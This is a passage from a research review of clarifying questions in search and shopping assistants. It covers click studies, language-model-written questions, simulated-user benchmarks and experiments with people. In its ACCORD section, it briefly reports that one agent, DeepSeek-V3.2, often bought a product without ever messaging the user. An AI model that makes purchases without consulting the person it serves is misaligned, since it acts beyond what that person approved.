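Tavakoli and colleagues (2022) found almost no link between a clarification pane's quality and its clicks. The pane with the best quality label was also the most-clicked pane for 36% of queries, compared with 33% for a pane chosen at random. At every engagement level, about three-quarters of panes were labeled good or very good.

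A year later, the same group reached a different conclusion from the same data. In *Online and Offline Evaluation in Search Clarification* (2023), Tavakoli, Trippas and colleagues reported that quality labels identified the most-clicked pane for 56% of queries, versus 31% for a random choice. The labels still ordered the remaining panes no better than chance.

The 56% figure is doubtful because it conflicts with another result in the same paper. The paper also reports nDCG@1, which here gives a score of 1 for choosing the most-clicked pane and partial credit for choosing any other pane that received clicks. The average nDCG@1 therefore can't be lower than the share of correct choices, but it was 0.43 for the quality labels and 0.40 for a random choice.

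Ties in the ratings are the most likely explanation. When workers rate panes on a five-point scale, several panes for a query often share the top rating, as they did for more than half of the queries in the 2022 paper. If the later count treated a query as a success whenever any of the tied panes was the most-clicked one, it would have overstated how well the labels identify that pane. Ranking programs that combined several of the workers' labels, and so probably produced fewer ties, found the most-clicked pane for only 34% to 43% of queries. Together, the two papers support at most a weak link between quality labels and clicks.

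A weak link between a question's quality and whether people click on it would not be surprising, since someone may ignore an excellent question because the first result already has what she wants, or click on a poor one because none of the results do.

Rahmani, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Clarifying the Path to User Satisfaction*, studied which questions the annotators of MIMICS and MIMICS-Duo judged useful. The annotators had not made the searches themselves. They preferred questions that asked for specific detail, and rated "What would you like to know about ...?" as good in 94% of cases in MIMICS and 75% in MIMICS-Duo. They also preferred panes with more answers. In MIMICS-Duo, they rated 65% of panes with two answers as good, compared with 75% of those with three and about 84% of those with four or five.

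The results for particular wordings rest on few examples. Annotators never rated "What are you trying to do?" as good in MIMICS-Manual, which contains only three cases of it, and always did in MIMICS-Duo, which has only 22 different questions in total. Click engagement also differed from the MIMICS-Manual ratings. Among the common wordings in MIMICS-Click, "What are you trying to do?" had the highest average engagement level (3.4) and "What would you like to know about ...?" had the lowest (0.6), although the two appeared with different queries.

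### Questions written by language models

Language models later made it possible to write new questions for any query and to produce answers to them on demand, which removes the need for a fixed stock. Siro, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *AGENT-CQ*, used models to write the questions, answer them and judge them:

1. GPT-4 writes many candidate questions for a query. In the most successful version, the researchers ran it at three settings of its temperature, which controls how varied its output is.
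2. The model scores each question for relevance and for how much it would clarify, and the system keeps the best ten.
3. GPT-3.5 reads the query, a description of what the user wants and the question, and answers as the user. The instructions vary how much it says and how readily it reveals the need.
4. Three copies of GPT-4o, with instructions to be strict, typical or lenient, rate each question from 1 to 10 on qualities such as clarity and usefulness.

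Siro and colleagues compared the new questions with the human-written ones in ClariQ. The GPT-4o judges gave the best set of model-written questions 8.4 for usefulness and the human-written ones 4.2. Thirty crowd workers ranked questions from five sources and also put that set first and the human-written questions last.

The form of the questions may explain much of this difference. About 81% of the human-written questions were yes-or-no questions, while 73% of the best model-written ones offered a choice of answers. If a query has four equally likely meanings and the system asks about one of them, the user will say "no" three times out of four, which leaves three meanings open unless she adds more detail. Such a question yields 0.81 bits of information on average, compared with 2 bits for one that lists all four meanings. The crowd workers wrote questions in sets that were meant to cover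 a query's facets together, so a single question unsurprisingly did poorly on its own, and a skilled librarian might have done much better.

Model-written questions were also longer and harder to read, averaging 16 words at a ninth-grade reading level (about age 14), compared with 10 words at a fifth-grade level for human-written ones. The usefulness ratings don't account for the extra reading effort.

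It is less clear how much the new questions improve search. With simulated answers and a ranking program based on the language model Llama, P@1 was 0.543 for the best model-written questions and 0.456 for the human-written ones. With BM25, the word-matching formula, the scores were 0.377 and 0.367. Human-written questions with human answers did slightly better than either, at 0.387. However, the average reciprocal rank is lower than P@1 in 14 of the 16 sets of published results. That is impossible if both were calculated in the standard way on the same rankings, because a relevant page in first place has a reciprocal rank of 1, so small differences between the scores are hard to trust.

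Simulated answers can seem natural and helpful to readers but still be less useful for search than human answers. Crowd workers who compared the two slightly preferred the simulated answers overall (42% to 40%, with the rest ties). Yet when Siro and colleagues replaced human answers with simulated ones and kept the questions the same, P@1 fell by 1.6 to 3.7 percentage points in all four search methods. They suggest this is because people's answers share more words with the original query.

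Siro and colleagues also tested question writing on ShARC, a dataset about rules such as eligibility for benefits. The model judges again preferred the model-written questions. However, the models that wrote them saw only the user's request, not the rule that applied to it. Nobody checked whether the answers would have shown if the user was eligible, which is the purpose of asking in this setting.

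### Deciding to ask, and using the reply

iKAT SCAI 2026, a shared task in which research groups test conversational systems on the same simulated users, provided a recent trial of clarification-need prediction. Bernard and colleagues entered two versions of their system that differed only in the predictor. One predictor was a BERT model (a small language model used here as a classifier) that had learned from synthetic examples and saw only the rewritten query. The other, MuSIc, had learned from technical-support conversations and ClariQ, and saw the whole conversation.

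A language model judged how well each version shared the initiative with the user, which includes asking questions at suitable times. The BERT version scored 3.00 out of 5 and the MuSIc version 3.16, a small difference given how much scores varied between conversations. The BERT version scored higher on user satisfaction, 3.16 to 2.84.

These scores don't show which predictor is better. The language model that controlled the system often skipped the search step, so the system supplied passages for only 41.5% of user messages with BERT and 14.5% with MuSIc. The difference in satisfaction may only reflect how often the system searched. Bernard and colleagues also didn't test a version without a predictor, so they couldn't tell whether predicting the need for clarification helped.

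Su and Healey evaluated the decision to ask separately from the quality of the final answer in PACIFIC, a dataset of conversations about company accounts. In one conversation, a user asks for the percentage change in net sales "in that period". The assistant should ask which product category she means, and she replies, "Frozen Kefir." The assistant then has to work out from earlier turns that the period is 2018 to 2019, find sales of $1.434 million and $1.617 million in a table, and calculate a rise of 12.76%.

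Su and Healey conclude that answering after clarification is now the bottleneck, because the trained models usually asked when they should but still got most of the final answers wrong. Another of their experiments supports treating the decision to ask and the ability to answer as separate skills. When they gave one model short written explanations of whether to ask or answer at each turn, it made the right decision in 96% of ambiguous cases, but only 13% of its final answers in those cases were correct.

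The evidence that the models misunderstood the user's reply is weaker, because other problems also lowered the scores. After training, the models answered only 38% and 36% of unambiguous questions correctly, so some of the errors probably came from reading tables and doing arithmetic. Su and Healey also counted any clarifying question as the right decision, even one about the wrong thing. The simulated user replied "irrelevant" to such questions, leaving the model without the information it needed.

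Training on more examples of clarification did not fix the problem. Su and Healey added artificial turns to the training conversations and varied the share that involved a clarifying question from 10% to 90%, but accuracy showed no clear trend. Both models date from 2024, so the problem may be less severe in the leading assistants of late 2026.

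## Tests with simulated users

Simulated users are programs that play the user and answer the system's questions. Researchers use them to test whole conversations without recruiting people each time. A dataset such as Qulac lets a researcher look up how someone would answer a single question, but a conversation may run for several turns, and the person may leave before it ends.

### How a simulated user is built

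A simulated user is a program with a hidden need, such as running headphones under $100, and a way of answering questions about it. The system under test receives only the query "headphones". If the system asks what the headphones are for, the program can look up a stored answer, apply a rule, or pass the need and the question to a language model, which writes a reply. In some designs, the program ends the conversation after a set number of questions, and the system fails the test.

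The designer also has to decide how the program responds when the system asks about something the need doesn't mention, such as colour. It could say that it doesn't mind, invent a preference or reply "unknown". A real shopper would usually have something to say, so this choice affects how useful the question appears.

Two studies from 2021 set the pattern for this work. Salle, Malmasi and colleagues built CoSearcher, a simulated user with adjustable patience and cooperativeness, to measure how much the benefit of asking clarifying questions depends on the user. Aliannejadi, Azzopardi and colleagues simulated searches on 49 TREC topics, with feedback either before or after the first results. Clarifying questions worked better before the results and suggested queries after them, but no combination was best in every case. The economic models described earlier compare the same two orders.

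### An agent that weighs the risk of asking

A system can correctly judge that a query needs clarifying and still ask a bad question. Wang and Ai's agent, introduced in *Controlling the Risk of Conversational Search via Reinforcement Learning* (2021), accounts for this by comparing the best answer and the best question it has found. They tested it on more data and more kinds of user in *Simulating and Modeling the Risk of Conversational Search* (2021), the source of the figures below.

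The main test uses 3,762 conversations from a Microsoft support forum. In each one, a customer describes a problem, helpers reply at least once before solving it, and the forum's users have voted for one reply as the answer. Wang and Ai treat the helpers' earlier replies as good clarifying questions, and the customer's responses as the simulated user's answers. Each conversation then runs as follows:

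1. One model ranks 100 possible answers, of which one is correct, and another ranks a set of possible questions. The wrong candidates come from other conversations.
2. The agent combines the customer's first message, the conversation so far, the top answer, the top few questions and their ranking scores into a description of the current state.
3. From this state, a small neural network predicts the reward for answering and the reward for asking. The agent does whichever has the higher prediction.
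4. If the agent answers, the conversation ends. If it asks a good question, the simulated user gives the customer's real reply and the process repeats. If it asks a bad one, the user either leaves or gives it another chance.

The network learns from the rewards it receives in practice conversations, a method called reinforcement learning. The reward for answering is the reciprocal rank of the correct answer, which is 1 for first place and 0.5 for second. A bad question gets a reward of −0.89. A good question gets 0.11 immediately, plus 0.89 times the best reward that the agent predicts for its next step. Wang and Ai kept the immediate reward small so that the agent would not learn to ask questions forever just to collect it.

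Suppose the agent expects 0.5 from answering now and 1 from answering after a good question. A good question is then worth 0.11 + 0.89 × 1 = 1. If p is the probability that its question is good, asking is worth p − 0.89(1 − p), which exceeds 0.5 only if p is above about 0.74. If the current answer is worth only 0.125, because the correct one is ranked eighth, the threshold falls to about 0.54. This resembles the value-of-information rule, with the risk of a bad question as the main downside of asking. But Wang and Ai chose the reward and penalty that gave the best ranking scores, so these values don't measure how much a bad question bothers real people.

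The simulated users differ in how many bad questions they tolerate. A user with a tolerance of zero leaves after the first bad question. The table gives the share of conversations that ended with the correct answer ranked first when there was no limit on the number of good questions.

| Bad questions tolerated | Always answer at once | Always ask one question first | Risk-aware agent | Best possible decisions |
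|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 39.9% | 37.9% | 44.6% | 50.3% |
| 1 | 39.9% | 43.7% | 46.5% | 54.7% |
| 2 | 39.9% | 46.0% | 47.9% | 55.9% |

With the least tolerant users, always asking did worse than answering at once. Every conversation in the data had at least one good question to ask, but the ranking model often failed to find it. With more tolerant users, always asking did better than answering at once, and the agent's lead over the best simple policy shrank from 4.7 percentage points to 1.9. On a harder set of conversations about the Ubuntu operating system, the agent found the correct answer for 16.8% of the least tolerant users, compared with 15.8% for answering at once.

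Wang and Ai also compared the agent with a classifier that predicts only whether a question is needed. The classifier did about as well as always asking one question, which is unsurprising because every conversation in its training data needed a question. They expect it to do better on data where some requests are already clear, so this test can't establish how much the agent gains by judging the question itself as well as whether one is needed.

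The definition of a bad question is also crude. A question counts as good only if a helper asked it in the original conversation, so a new question that would have solved the problem counts as bad. Most of the bad questions are probably far off topic, because they come from other people's conversations. A modern assistant is more likely to ask relevant but unnecessary questions, and people may react to those differently.

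In another test, the simulated users answered at most two questions in total. With the simpler of two ranking models, this limit lowered the agent's success by less than one percentage point. It removed few questions, since the average conversation contained only 1.7 clarifying questions.

### Asking in the middle of a search

Newer search agents run many searches in a row and use each result to plan the next, so an early wrong guess can spoil the rest. Tao, Deng and colleagues (2026) test this in *When Search Agents Should Ask* with DiscoBench, a set of 211 questions, mainly in Chinese, containing 463 ambiguities.

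To answer one question, an agent must identify an award-winning game from the Chinese studio Pathea, find the publisher of the game that came before it, and continue from there. Two of Pathea's games had won awards, and an agent that chooses the wrong one can still find a real publisher and carry on with no sign of the mistake. If the agent instead asks which game the user means, the simulated user (Google's Gemini 3 Flash) gives a prepared clue, the name of the award.

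Tao and colleagues divide each question into steps, called checkpoints. For the checkpoints where an agent asked the user something, they report how often it asked about the right ambiguity, and how often it both did so and passed the checkpoint. These are the results for five of the eleven models when the instructions did not mention ambiguity:

| Model | Final answer correct | Asked the right question | Asked it and made progress | Questions per task |
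|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 43.1% | 93.8% | 89.2% | 0.84 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.8% | 87.8% | 82.2% | 0.81 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 39.8% | 92.0% | 88.3% | 0.58 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 16.1% | 78.6% | 60.7% | 0.61 |
| Qwen3.6-Max | 12.3% | 94.7% | 89.5% | 0.07 |

Most of the models asked good questions but too few. The average task contained 2.2 ambiguities, yet every model averaged less than one question per task. Qwen3.6-Max had the best record when it asked, but it hardly ever asked. When the instructions warned about ambiguity, the average accuracy of the ten models with usable results rose from 28.6% to 33.7%. Newer models may ask more readily, but it is also useful to test them separately on when they ask and what they ask.

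Ambiguity accounts for much of the difficulty. When Tao and colleagues gave Gemini 3.1 Pro the original, unambiguous questions, its accuracy rose from 40.8% to 81.0%. At 146 ambiguous checkpoints that nine of the models all reached, agents that searched and then asked passed 93.4% of the time, compared with 56.5% for those that guessed after at most three searches and 51.9% for those that guessed after more.

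Tao and colleagues take this to mean that agents often notice several candidates but keep searching instead of asking a question. That is plausible, but the agents chose their own behaviour and may have searched longest at the hardest checkpoints. The 93.4% also reflects an unusually helpful user, because the researchers kept only ambiguities that a single clue could settle and wrote that clue in advance.

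### From one question to three

The simulated user in *Clarify-Then-Search* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) is much less helpful. The benchmark contains 518 requests based on real queries to the Chinese search engine Baidu. Each request has a full version and a blurred version without details such as the date, place or purpose. The model under test sees only the blurred version and writes one to three questions. The simulated user answers from the full version and must say "unknown" if the answer is not there.

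A separate model then rewrites the blurred request using only the questions and answers, and the search agent WebDancer carries out the new request. The score, from 0 to 100, is the weighted share of important facts the agent recovers, with half credit for incomplete ones. The list of facts comes from an earlier run of WebDancer on the full request. Without questions, the average score was 19.4.

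| Model writing the questions | One question | Two questions | Three questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 26.5 | 27.1 | 26.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 25.9 | 26.2 | 27.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25.9 | 26.9 | 27.1 |
| ERNIE 4.5 Turbo | 23.5 | 26.4 | 28.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 23.2 | 26.6 | 26.5 |
| Kimi K2 | 22.7 | 25.6 | 26.6 |
| Qwen3-235B | 22.5 | 26.0 | 26.2 |

The ranking changes with the number of questions. GPT-5.2 comes first with one or two questions and sixth with three, while Baidu's ERNIE rises from fourth to first. Huang and colleagues suggest that a model limited to one question scores well by finding the most important gap, while a model allowed more scores well by choosing a good set. However, six of the seven scores for three questions are within one point of each other, so the order of those six means little.

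ERNIE's lead needs a further check, because ERNIE also plays the user, rewrites the request, extracts the list of facts and judges the result. It may handle questions in its own style better than others. Huang and colleagues replaced the judge with GPT and Claude models and found the same order for GPT-5.2 and ERNIE, but only for one question, where ERNIE was behind anyway.

They attribute the benefit of extra questions to the greater chance of getting at least one usable answer. With three questions, though, GPT-5.2 got no usable answer in only 19% of cases, compared with 39% for ERNIE, and still scored lower. Either ERNIE's questions drew out more useful details, or the rest of the system made better use of the details it got.

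When asked one question, the simulated user answered "unknown" 60% to 70% of the time. The rate was highest for questions about location, at 75% to 87%. But "unknown" only means that the full query doesn't contain the information. Someone looking for a good dentist may not type the name of her town, but she could give it if asked. So the test probably underestimates the value of questions about facts that people know but leave out of their queries.

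The models also write all their questions before seeing any answers, so they can't ask follow-ups, such as a question about long flights after a person says she wants headphones for travel. The test therefore measures the value of a short questionnaire more than that of a conversation.

### When the user changes the goal

In the tests so far, the user's need stays the same from start to finish. *When Users Change Their Minds* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, September 2026) examines what happens when it changes. Its 125 main test tasks include computer code, mathematics, database queries, summaries and function calls, in which a model fills in the fields of a command to another program. They are not mainly search tasks, but their answers can be checked, so a mistake about the current goal shows up in the score.

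A simulated user states some requirements and then adds, deletes or replaces others over several turns. For example, it might ask for a program in one language and later switch to another, or impose a condition and then withdraw it. Zhang and colleagues kept a withdrawn condition only if obeying it would change the grade. At the end, the user asks for the final answer without summarising its current requirements. In the unedited version of each task, the model receives the final requirements directly.

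All eight models did much worse when they had to work out the final requirements from the conversation. They got 58% to 64% of the unedited tasks completely right, but 18% to 26% of those with the most edits. Claude Opus 4.7's score fell from 59.2% to 18.4%.

Conversation length was not the main cause of the lower scores. Zhang and colleagues tested one model, Qwen3.5-122B, which averaged 0.778 on the unedited tasks and 0.469 on the edited conversations. It scored 0.734 when they gave it all the requirements at the start and then added turns that left them unchanged. On the 21 function-call tasks, which are probably the closest to filling in a shopping or travel request, it scored 0.952 unedited, 0.667 edited and 0.952 with the added turns.

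Some of the loss in the edited conversations may come from the need to piece the task together rather than from changes of mind. In those conversations the model received the requirements gradually, while in the long conversations without edits it had all of them from the first turn. Testing a conversation that reveals the same requirements one by one and withdraws none would help to separate the two effects.

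Zhang and colleagues use the term "intent drift" for a system that keeps acting on the user's old goal after the user has revised it. This is the opposite of recommender drift. A shopping assistant would make this mistake if it kept applying a $100 limit after the shopper had raised it.

Restating the final goal helped in a separate test with 100 live tasks such as deliveries and travel bookings. The average score was 0.697 when the goal never changed, 0.594 when it changed without a final restatement, and 0.720 when the simulated user ended by restating everything it wanted. But the share of tasks that were completely right was 19% in all three conditions, so the restatement recovered only partial credit. The simulated user wrote the restatement, and an assistant that had misunderstood the user could not have written the same one.

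Zhang and colleagues had a program update the list of current requirements and insert it before each answer. This raised Qwen's score on the main tasks from 0.367 to 0.467. A perfectly accurate list raised it to 0.549, still well below the 0.778 for the unedited tasks. The model therefore made many mistakes even when given the correct goal. In a later run, a plain recap of the conversation (0.441) did about as well as the more elaborate list (0.428).

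### Preferences that appear along the way

A shopper may also change her goal because of something the assistant shows her. *ACCORD* (August 2026) includes such cases in 100 shopping tasks and 100 travel tasks. Some preferences are fixed but unstated, and some are flexible. Others are impossible to meet, so the agent has to find out what the user would accept instead. A "triggered" preference appears only when the agent mentions a particular feature. For example, someone shopping for running shoes might learn that some have carbon-fibre plates and decide she wants them.

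A language model plays the user, with instructions about when to reveal each preference. A second call to a language model checks each reply against the instructions and asks for another if it breaks them. The strongest agent, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had these average scores out of 1 in the tasks it completed:

| Kind of preference | Shopping | Travel |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed but unstated | 0.80 | 0.88 |
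| Flexible | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Impossible, with an acceptable alternative | 0.82 | 0.61 |
| Triggered by something the agent mentions | 0.23 | 0.65 |

Flexible preferences score well partly because an agent gets some credit even if it fails to meet them. Triggered preferences were the hardest for every agent in shopping, but not in travel, where several agents did slightly worse with impossible ones. One likely reason is that in travel, an agent chooses from about 14 options per booking and may mention the right feature while describing a few of them, whereas the shop has 1.2 million products. The shopping figure is also less certain, because the 100 tasks contain only about 35 triggered preferences.

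At best, the agents satisfied everything the user wanted in 29% of shopping tasks and 21% of travel tasks. Telling them to consider their uncertainty before each step made no consistent difference. Some agents rarely messaged the user. DeepSeek-V3.2 bought a product without messaging the user in more than half of the shopping tasks it completed under ordinary instructions.

In *ACCORD*, however, triggered preferences are set before the conversation starts. The researchers choose a product, pick an unusual feature it has, and tell the simulated user to reveal a wish for that feature when the agent mentions it, so the wish always points towards the right product. If the agent mentions another feature, the user deflects the remark and forms no new preference. A real shopper, by contrast, might start to want noise cancelling after hearing about it, whether or not it suits her.

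Psychologists have long argued that people often construct preferences while choosing, rather than simply recalling them. In experiments that Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic published in 1971, many people chose a bet with a good chance of a small win over one with a small chance of a large win, yet put a higher price on the bet they had turned down. The way the researchers asked affected which bet people seemed to prefer.

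Supporters of this view can argue that an assistant should help people construct preferences as well as discover them. It might show a shopper a cheap, light pair of headphones beside an expensive, quiet one and explain the difference before asking for her budget, so that she has a better idea of what she is giving up when she answers. If it only asked what she already wanted, she would give a quick answer about noise cancelling without ever having tried it.

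But the same conversation could steer her. Her final preference can depend on which products the assistant compares, the order in which they appear and which features it mentions. A score based on that preference doesn't show whether the assistant helped or steered her, a problem that also arises when measuring a question's value. A better test would vary the examples and their order, and check whether people with similar needs made similar choices and still endorsed them later. A simulated user with a fixed script can't provide that evidence.

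### Wrong answers and users who leave

Most of these simulated users answer accurately from a written description, and only those in Wang and Ai's tests ever leave out of annoyance. Real users misread questions and get tired. DiscoBench's designers and *ACCORD* acknowledge that real users are noisier, and *ACCORD* does not measure frustration.

In DiscoBench, asking after a search led to success 93.4% of the time, compared with 56.5% for guessing early. If a wrong clue always led to failure, then by a rough calculation about 40% of the clues would have to be wrong before asking lost its advantage. This leaves a wide margin for human error, provided that the difference is really due to asking.

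In *Clarify-Then-Search*, a much smaller share of users would have to leave to cancel the gain from an extra question. Going from one question to two raised GPT-5.2's average score from 26.5 to 27.1. That gain would disappear if 2.2% of users left because of the second question and got nothing. For ERNIE, the gain would disappear at 11% for the second question and 7% for the third.

Wang and Ai's simulated users leave after too many bad questions, but the researchers chose how many they would tolerate. Always asking a question does worse than answering at once if users tolerate no bad questions, but better if they tolerate one. Finding out which tolerance is more realistic requires observing real people.

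## Experiments with people: how many questions, and how good

Simulated users answer as many questions as their designers allow. Researchers have recruited real people to shop or search the web with systems that ask clarifying questions, to find out how many they will answer and how accurately. Most participants were paid or were university volunteers, and the researchers usually chose their tasks, so the participants may have been more patient than ordinary users.

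### Finding a known product by answering questions

Zou, Kanoulas and Liu (2020), in *An Empirical Study of Clarifying Question-Based Systems*, built a shopping system that works like the game of twenty questions. Each participant chose a category of Amazon products and received a target product from it. She read its title and description and looked at its picture. The target then disappeared, and the system began asking questions, such as whether "rosewood" was relevant to the target. She could answer "yes", "no" or "not sure", or stop at any time. After each answer, the system showed the sixteen products it ranked highest, together with the next question.

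The system chose each question to split the likely products as evenly as possible, so a correct answer would rule out about half of them. Fifty-three people used a version that ignored their answers and substituted the correct ones from the product's description. Forty-eight people used a second version that relied on their actual answers, including the mistakes.

| | System used the correct answers | System used people's own answers |
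|---|---|---|
| Average questions answered per product | 11.4 | 21 |
| Median | 7 | 14 |
| Average time per answer | 7.1 seconds | 6.2 seconds |
| Answers that contradicted the description | 17.3% | 12.2% |
| "Not sure" answers | 9.6% | 9.5% |
| Stopped because they had found the product | 77% | 38% |
| Stopped because they were tired of answering | 14% | 34% |
| Stopped because the questions were irrelevant | 7% | 22% |
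| Found the system helpful | 84% | 66% |

Wrong answers greatly increase the number of questions needed, because each one pushes the right product down the list. A yes-or-no answer that is always correct and splits the products evenly carries one bit of information. In the second version, 13.5% of the definite answers were wrong, which reduces the information per answer to about 0.43 bits. People should therefore have needed more than twice as many questions. The average number of questions rose by a factor of only 1.8, perhaps because many people gave up early.

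Participants gave their reasons for stopping in a questionnaire at the end. The percentages fit about 56 completed questionnaires for the first version and 50 for the second, so about 8 people would have stopped from fatigue in one and 17 in the other. The difference is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

A few questions received almost nothing but wrong answers, while the overall error rate stayed about the same throughout a conversation, so carelessness doesn't explain all of the wrong answers. The instructions told people to answer "yes" if a word appeared in the product's description, but the question was whether the word was relevant. Someone might reasonably call "kitchen" relevant to chopsticks whose description never uses the word, and the system would count that as a mistake. A plainer question, such as whether headphones are for running or travel, should produce fewer errors.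 On the other hand, these participants had just read the description, and the researchers had removed anyone who seemed to answer at random. Ordinary shoppers may know much less about what they are looking for.

The earlier headphones example assumed a 15% error rate, which halved the value of asking. The measured range of 12% to 17% makes that assumption reasonable for questions of this kind. It also casts doubt on the many tests in which simulated users never make a mistake.

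The participants were probably more patient than ordinary shoppers. They had agreed to do the task for $2.50, and the crowdsourcing site had identified them as high-performing workers, so they had reason to finish. Each was looking for one particular product and would recognise it when it appeared, whereas a shopper who would be happy with many different headphones can stop at the first decent pair. The system also had no search box or filters, so answering another question was the only way to change the list. Zou and colleagues acknowledge that the setting was artificial and that the system's novelty may have affected the results.

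Other differences suggest that real shoppers may be more willing to answer questions than the participants were. The participants didn't need the product, whereas someone about to spend $240 has a good reason to answer a few questions carefully. Questions built from single words in product descriptions are also duller than those a good assistant would ask. Even so, a designer can't safely assume that shoppers will answer eleven questions. When the researchers asked participants how many they would be willing to answer, about half said six to ten.

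### Useful, useless and off-topic questions in web search

On a search page, people can ignore a clarifying question and read the results underneath. *Users Meet Clarifying Questions* (Zou, Aliannejadi and colleagues, 2023) studied how the quality of the questions affects people's searches in this setting. In the study, 106 students and staff from two universities used a search page modelled on Bing and saved the pages they thought were relevant. Detailed results appear in Zou's doctoral thesis, *Improving Search and Recommendation by Asking Clarifying Questions* (2021).

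One task was to find the scientific name of Idaho's state flower. An off-topic question was about the state flag. A related but useless one was about what the person wanted to know about the flower, but its suggested answers left out the scientific name, which a useful question included. The system chose at random which question to show, and clicking an answer started a new search. The table compares the results pages people reached by clicking an answer to each kind of question with those from searches without questions.

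| | No question | Off-topic | Related but useless | Useful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct pages saved per results page | 0.73 | 0.07 | 0.79 | 1.17 |
| Quality of the top ten results (nDCG@10, from 0 to 1) | 0.27 | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.42 |
| Time on the results page | 56 seconds | 37 seconds | 34 seconds | 74 seconds |

Useful questions led people to save 0.44 more correct pages per results page, a gain of about a third of a standard deviation. Off-topic questions lowered the number by 0.66. Much of that loss occurs because clicking an answer to an off-topic question, such as one about a flag, brings up results on that topic.

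The figures in the thesis give little support to the published summary's claim that middling questions are harmful too. People who clicked on middling questions, which were related but useless, saved about as many correct pages as people who saw no question, and spent less time on the results. They did worse than people who clicked on useful questions, but not clearly worse than people who saw none.

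These comparisons also depend on who chose to click. Over whole sessions, people who saw at least one useful question and clicked on answers saved 3.17 correct pages and rated their satisfaction at 3.26 out of 5, compared with 2.40 pages and a rating of 2.88 for people who saw no questions. But people who saw questions and ignored them all saved about 2.6 correct pages and took 136 to 171 seconds, compared with 205 seconds for people who saw none. Ignoring a question can hardly make someone search faster, so the people who ignored them probably had easier searches or were better at searching. Similar differences could explain part of the apparent benefit of clicking.

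A fairer test would compare everyone who saw a useful question with everyone who saw none, whether or not they clicked. That would include the burden on people who read the question and got nothing from it. Those who ignored all the questions rated their satisfaction at about 2.7, slightly lower than the 2.88 from people who saw no questions, but the difference was not statistically significant.

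People were good at recognising useful questions, clicking on 62% of them, compared with 17% of the related but useless ones and 11% of the off-topic ones. They clicked less often as a session went on, choosing 40% of the questions shown with their first query, 11% of those shown with their fourth and none by the eighth. Some of this decline may be because people whom a question had helped could finish early, and so never reached the later queries.

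### When a poor question comes first

A bad first question can also put people off later ones. In the thesis, people clicked on 74% of useful questions when they hadn't already seen a worse one. The figure fell to 50% after an off-topic question and 47% after a related but useless one. Zou, Sun and colleagues studied this effect in more detail in *Asking Clarifying Questions*. They gave 89 paid participants four web-search tasks, such as planning a trip to Bellevue, Washington, and varied the order of good, middling and poor questions.

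| Questions in the session | Average satisfaction, out of 5 | Found the system helpful |
|---|---|---|
| A poor one, then another poor one | 2.97 | 48% |
| A poor one, then a good one | 3.04 | 56% |
| A good one, then a poor one | 3.28 | 64% |
| A good one, then another good one | 3.33 | 65% |

Satisfaction differed by about 0.3 points depending on the quality of the earlier question, but by less than 0.1 depending on the quality of the later one. A good follow-up therefore did little to make up for a poor earlier question. The groups overlap, because a session with several questions can belong to more than one row, and the researchers didn't report whether the differences were statistically significant. The pattern does match the fall in clicks in the thesis, where a poor question also made people less interested in a good one.

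Sessions without any questions had an average satisfaction of 3.33, the same as those with two good ones. But the sessions with two questions may have been harder, because a session could include two only if the person searched at least twice, while people without questions averaged 1.83 searches. The equal scores therefore don't show that good questions are worthless. The same problem affects the comparison of session length, which was about 120 seconds with two good questions and 67 seconds with none.

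Zou and colleagues also compared two systems. One showed a question with every search, whether or not the question was good, and the other showed only good questions. For the first system, the table covers sessions with at least one good question.

| | No questions | A question every time | Good questions only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct pages saved | 1.86 | 2.47 | 2.96 |
| Session time | 67 seconds | 109 seconds | 90 seconds |
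| Correct pages per minute | 1.7 | 1.4 | 2.0 |
| Average satisfaction, out of 5 | 3.33 | 3.32 | 3.65 |

Compared with asking every time, showing only good questions raised satisfaction by 0.33 points, or about 0.3 standard deviations, and correct pages by about 0.15 standard deviations. These effects are modest, and chance could have produced them, because the percentages reported for the good-only group are consistent with as few as 25 sessions. The rate of finding correct pages is also a doubtful sign of quality, because people who saw only poor questions found 1.9 per minute, more than people who saw none, yet were the least satisfied of all, at 3.00.

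To show only good questions, a system has to recognise them in advance. The researchers trained a small language model to do this, using the query, the question, its answers, the titles of the results and the person's earlier behaviour. It was right 75.5% of the time, compared with about 50% for always showing or always hiding the question. But it was trained to predict whether people would click, which is not quite the same as whether the question would help them. Its accuracy fell to 51.7% without data on how long the person's cursor had rested on earlier questions, so it would be much less useful for a person's first question, which seems to matter most.

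### When human shopping assistants ask

In *Ask or Recommend*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2024) had people play the assistant as well as the customer. Their 196 participants, students and staff from two universities, held 904 conversations. The customer imagined a product she wanted, and the assistant could ask about it or search Amazon and recommend something. The assistants asked only 291 clarifying questions, fewer than one for every three conversations.

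Assistants usually asked questions early. After a greeting, the assistant asked a question 75% of the time. Once the customer had described what she wanted, this fell to about 10%, and the assistant recommended products 86% of the time. Assistants also asked more when the search results were more varied. The value-of-information rule would suggest this, since a wrong guess is more likely when very different products match the request.

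Customers found their product in 95% of cases when the assistant asked a question after the greeting, 88% when the question followed the customer's description, and 67% when it came later. Ma and colleagues conclude that systems should ask early. However, assistants had more reason to ask late when the search was going badly, and they asked so few late questions that the 67% figure probably rests on a handful of conversations. To separate the effect of timing from the difficulty of the search, the researchers would have to randomly assign when assistants ask.

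They also found that satisfaction fell as the number of questions rose, but the same difficulty applies, since hard requests may lead to both more questions and less satisfied customers. Conversations with more questions also turned up more relevant products, so customers may have tolerated the questions but still found them tiresome. Customers were less satisfied when the assistant took longer to write a question, which suggests that some of the dissatisfaction comes from waiting. A language model that replies in a second or two would remove most of that dissatisfaction.

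### Voice and images

A person listening to a voice assistant can't skim a list of answers. *Toward Voice Query Clarification* (Kiesel et al., 2018) compared seven ways of clarifying an ambiguous spoken query. The best one depended on the number and length of the possible answers. People were not dissatisfied when the assistant asked for clarification, and sometimes enjoyed it. Their experience varied with how well they knew the language. In the web-search study with 106 participants, beginners in English clicked on 56% of useful questions, compared with 68% for native speakers.

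Pictures might make clarifying questions easier to answer, for example when a shopper knows what style of dress she wants but not its name. Siro, Abbasiantaeb and colleagues tested this with 73 people in *Do Images Clarify?* (2025). Thirty-six answered clarifying questions, and the other 37 rewrote a query after reading a clarifying question. Everyone saw some questions with images and some without.

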